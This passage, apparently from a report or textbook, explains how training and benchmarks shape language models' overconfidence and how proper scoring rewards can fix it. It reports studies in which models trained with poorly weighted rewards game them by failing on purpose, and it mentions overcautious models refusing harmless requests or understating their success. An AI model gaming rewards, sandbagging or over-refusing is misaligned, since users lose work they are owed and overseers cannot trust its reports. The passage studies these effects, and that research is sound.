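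An experimenter could test whether an agent's self-praise reflects an inflated view of its ability by asking for predictions as well as explanations. Suppose an agent fixes 90% of bugs when the reports name the faulty file and 30% when they don't. After a series of successes with the file names, it would explain its results and then estimate its success rate without them. If it praised its own skill but still predicted 30%, the praise would not reflect an inflated estimate. If it predicted 80%, it might have credited its own skill for successes that depended on the file names, but it might also have started out that optimistic, as many models do. The experiment would therefore need a second copy of the agent that makes the same prediction without seeing the record, and a third that sees the record presented as another agent's. The result would be evidence of self-serving attribution only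 if the record raised the prediction more when it appeared to be the agent's own.

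## How training shapes self-assessment and how it can be corrected

Many models are optimistic about their abilities before they have any record of successes to misread, so at least part of their overconfidence must come from training. After teaching a language model to predict text, developers tune it on examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and tasks that software can mark, such as maths problems. Researchers have traced overconfidence to the preferences, the marking, and the tests developers use to compare models.

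### Answers that sound sure

To train a model on human preferences, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, the language model will learn to sound confident.

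Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias. They took pairs of answers in which one was better and made two copies of each answer, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other, even when the answer was the worse of its pair.

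Leng and colleagues didn't test human raters, so this doesn't show that people have the same bias. Preference data rarely include confidence scores, so the reward models were scoring a kind of response that was rare in their training data. The models may have learned the bias from people who liked a confident tone, or it may be an accident of how they generalise.

Leng and colleagues also found that models' confidence scores were mostly high after preference training and more varied before it. But accuracy can also rise. In their main experiments with Meta's Llama 3 8B, standard preference training lowered calibration error in nine of 12 comparisons. On school maths problems with written-out working, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. The evidence that preference training raises confidence is stronger than the evidence that it widens the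 gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model therefore maximizes its expected score by always guessing. A guess with probability $q$ of being right earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a random guess at a stranger's birthday raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

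A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so a developer choosing between them by accuracy would have picked o4-mini, even though it guessed.

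This is an argument about incentives, and neither paper trains models under different marking rules to see whether their confidence changes. It also explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A student who guesses in an exam may know it's a guess, and a model could likewise answer a question while putting its chance of being right at 10%.

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

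$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model with an 80% chance of being right should answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points and the same model should abstain.

### Marking only the final answer

When software can check an answer, developers often reward the model with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 99% sure of a wrong answer gets the same zero as one that is 20% sure. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward does nothing to make confident errors less likely.

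In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models under eight rewards that differed mainly in how they treated stated confidence. Models rewarded for correctness alone were generally the most overconfident. This is the most direct evidence for any of the three causes, because the researchers changed the reward and kept the rest of the training largely the same.

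But a model may be overconfident before it is trained with a reward, and remain so afterward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, before the study's reinforcement learning, answered 40% of one set of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.53. Training it for correctness alone raised its accuracy to 63% and lowered the error to 0.37. Calibration got worse only on six kinds of question it hadn't trained on, where the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 and accuracy hardly changed.

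These training experiments, and the ones below, used models with at most 14 billion parameters. They show the effects a given reward can have, but developers of the largest models may train them differently.

### Deriving a better reward

Suppose a model's true chance of answering a question correctly is $q$, and the model states that chance as $p$. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the reward is just $y$, its expected value is $q$, so the model can state any confidence $p$ without changing its expected reward.

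Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error of the stated chance:

$$R = y - (p-y)^2$$

The answer is right with probability $q$, when the squared error is $(1-p)^2$, and wrong with probability $1-q$, when it is $p^2$. The expected squared error is therefore

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q - 2pq + p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Subtracting this from $q$ gives the expected reward:

$$E[R] = q - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2 = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

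The last term is never negative and is zero only when $p = q$, so the model gets its highest average score by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 40%, the model scores 0.16 on average by stating 40% and −0.09 by stating 90%. A model that states its true chance scores $q^2$ on average, which rises with $q$, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Some sensible-looking scores lack it. If a model that stated confidence $p$ gained $p$ points for a right answer and lost $p$ for a wrong one, its expected score would be $(2q-1)p$, where $q$ is its chance of being right. It would then score best on average by stating 100% whenever $q$ was above one half and 0% whenever $q$ was below.

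### Why the model must also earn something for being right

Without the reward for correctness, a model that accurately states its probability $q$ of being right has an expected reward of $-q(1-q)$, which is highest when $q$ is 0 or 1. The model can therefore get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters this way, its accuracy fell almost to zero on every set of questions.

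Giving the squared error too much weight causes a milder version of the same problem. If the weight is 2, an accurate model expects

$$q - 2q(1-q) = q(2q-1)$$

This is negative when $q$ is below one half, so the model does better by failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues saw this on a set of reading questions, where accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of maths problems but hardly changed on another. A model trained with this kind of reward might answer "Unknown" and state a confidence of zero. With a weight of 1 or less, failing on purpose never increases the expected reward.

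### Results with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues trained their model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers depend on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They also trained a version on maths problems. The table compares their combined reward with a reward for correctness alone.

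| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Combined | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | Combined | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
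| Maths | Maths | Combined | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Maths | Five other sets | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Five other sets | Combined | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, and discrimination improved too. The model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but the analysis wasn't the main reason for the improvement. On HotpotQA, asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the model trained with the combined reward skipped the analysis, its error was only 0.09.

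The gain in discrimination may not be typical. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used the same reward on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of maths problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Discrimination may have been easier to learn on HotpotQA, since a model can detect that a paragraph is missing.

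Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to how rarely models state low confidence. They sampled answers from three models and found stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of them. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from what it tries. If it states a particular confidence value with probability $\pi$, and that value earns $u$ on average while the model's overall average is $J$, the training pushes it towards that value with strength

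$$\pi\,(u - J)$$

A model might have a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, but state its chance as 95% in 99 out of 100 attempts and as 40% in the other. Based on only the squared-error part of the reward, training would push the model towards stating 40% with a strength of 0.003. The push would be about 25 times as strong if the model stated the two values equally often.

Their remedy is to have the model practice stating a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a new confidence, halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, right answers get 65% and wrong ones 15%. They then train the model on equal numbers of answers at each confidence value, without training it to imitate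 the reasoning in wrong answers. This improved calibration and discrimination under all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

### Scoring an agent at every step

An agent's early steps may be neither right nor wrong in themselves, so it is hard to score its confidence in each one. The October 2026 paper *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* instead trains a Qwen2.5-7B agent to predict whether it will complete the whole task. At each step, the agent chooses an action and states its chance of success. After the attempt, each estimate receives a reward based on its squared error against the final result. The agent makes six attempts at each task during training, which gives it both successes and failures to learn from on some tasks.

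In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. The agent still completed roughly one in five tasks.

Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts tend to run longer. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but stating 5.7% at every step would also have scored 0.054.

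More usefully, the agent also got better at telling early on which attempts would succeed. AUROC for the first three steps of an attempt rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%.

High confidence can be right because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is nearly over. To separate these explanations, the study compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. AUROC in the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, so there was no detectable improvement. The agent had learned to recognise tasks it would probably fail, but not to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Only 15 to 20 tasks in each version had both a success and a failure, so the test could easily have missed a small gain. In TextWorld, a set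 of text adventure games, the agent got better at telling attempts apart in the early steps, but the gain disappeared when the study counted all the steps.

For a coding agent, the first skill would help a manager decide which bugs to give to a person. The second would help the agent decide when to abandon a patch and start again.

### Compared with rescaling afterwards

Recalibration after training takes much less compute because it doesn't change the model. But as the example of Flat and Split showed, rescaling the estimates corrects only their level and can't improve discrimination.

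On HotpotQA, rescaling alone could have achieved most of the combined reward's improvement in Brier score. The correctness-only model's scores match those of a model that always states 100% confidence. Replacing each 100% with 63% would reduce its calibration error on those questions to zero and its Brier score from 0.37 to 0.23, compared with 0.21 under the combined reward. Its AUROC would stay at 0.50.

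Recalibration can do more if it uses information beyond the model's stated confidence. For example, a coding agent might fix 90% of bugs when the report names a file and 30% when it doesn't, but state 80% confidence for all of them. A separate correction for each kind of report would raise the first estimate to 90% and lower the second to 30%.

Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to read each finished answer and estimate the chance that it was right. On maths problems, this model had the same calibration error as the model trained with the combined reward (0.10) and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. On other kinds of question, its AUROC was only 0.55, compared with 0.60, and a user has to run two large models instead of one. A company that uses an agent for one kind of work might still prefer the two-model approach.

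### When tasks, tools or models change

Calibration learned on one task carries over only partly to others. After training on HotpotQA, the model's calibration error was 0.03 on similar questions but 0.21 on the other datasets. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. An error of 0.21 is much better than the 0.46 from training for correctness alone, but it is still too large to rely on the model's confidence scores without checking them.

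These experiments didn't test what happens when an agent gets new tools or a developer replaces the model. Either change could make the agent's confidence inaccurate, since changing the harness alone moved Claude Opus 4.5's success rate by 36 points in the CORE-Bench runs described earlier. During reinforcement learning, a model has to keep adjusting its confidence as it improves, but that adjustment stops when training ends. A developer who changes the tools or the model should therefore measure calibration again on tasks with known outcomes.

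### Could the correction go too far?

The squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so in theory it doesn't favour caution, but other proper scoring rules can. Tan and colleagues compared rewards that penalise overestimates to different degrees, and found that models were generally less overconfident when the penalty was heavier. On one set of maths problems, the reward with the heaviest penalty produced well-calibrated confidence. But on the easy problems in another set, accuracy with that reward was only 33%, compared with 53% for the reward based on correctness alone, even though failing on purpose shouldn't have increased the model's reward in either case.

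Caution can also make a model withhold answers it would have got right. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each factual question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Hu and colleagues describe similar drawbacks in other settings, such as refusing harmless requests or calling a tool for a question the model could answer without one.

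A model can be right to abstain even though some of the answers it withholds would have been correct. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a model with an 80% chance of success should abstain. A model is too cautious when it underestimates its chance of success by enough to change the decision. Suppose a coding agent has an 80% chance of fixing each bug but states 45%, and its users call in a programmer whenever the estimate is below 50%. The programmer will get every bug, including the four in five that the agent would have fixed.

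### Accurate confidence and its causes

A model with calibrated confidence can still be wrong about why it succeeds. If the coding agent in the file-name example sees only reports with file names and states a 90% chance of success each time, it is perfectly calibrated, even if it attributes its success entirely to its own ability. The combined reward depends only on the stated chance and the outcome, so the agent's explanation doesn't affect it.

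The mistake would matter once the reports no longer included file names. Training on reports with and without them would reward the agent for predicting a 90% chance of success with file names and a 30% chance without them. The agent would then have learned to use the file names in its predictions, but the reward still wouldn't depend on whether it mentioned them when asked why it had succeeded.
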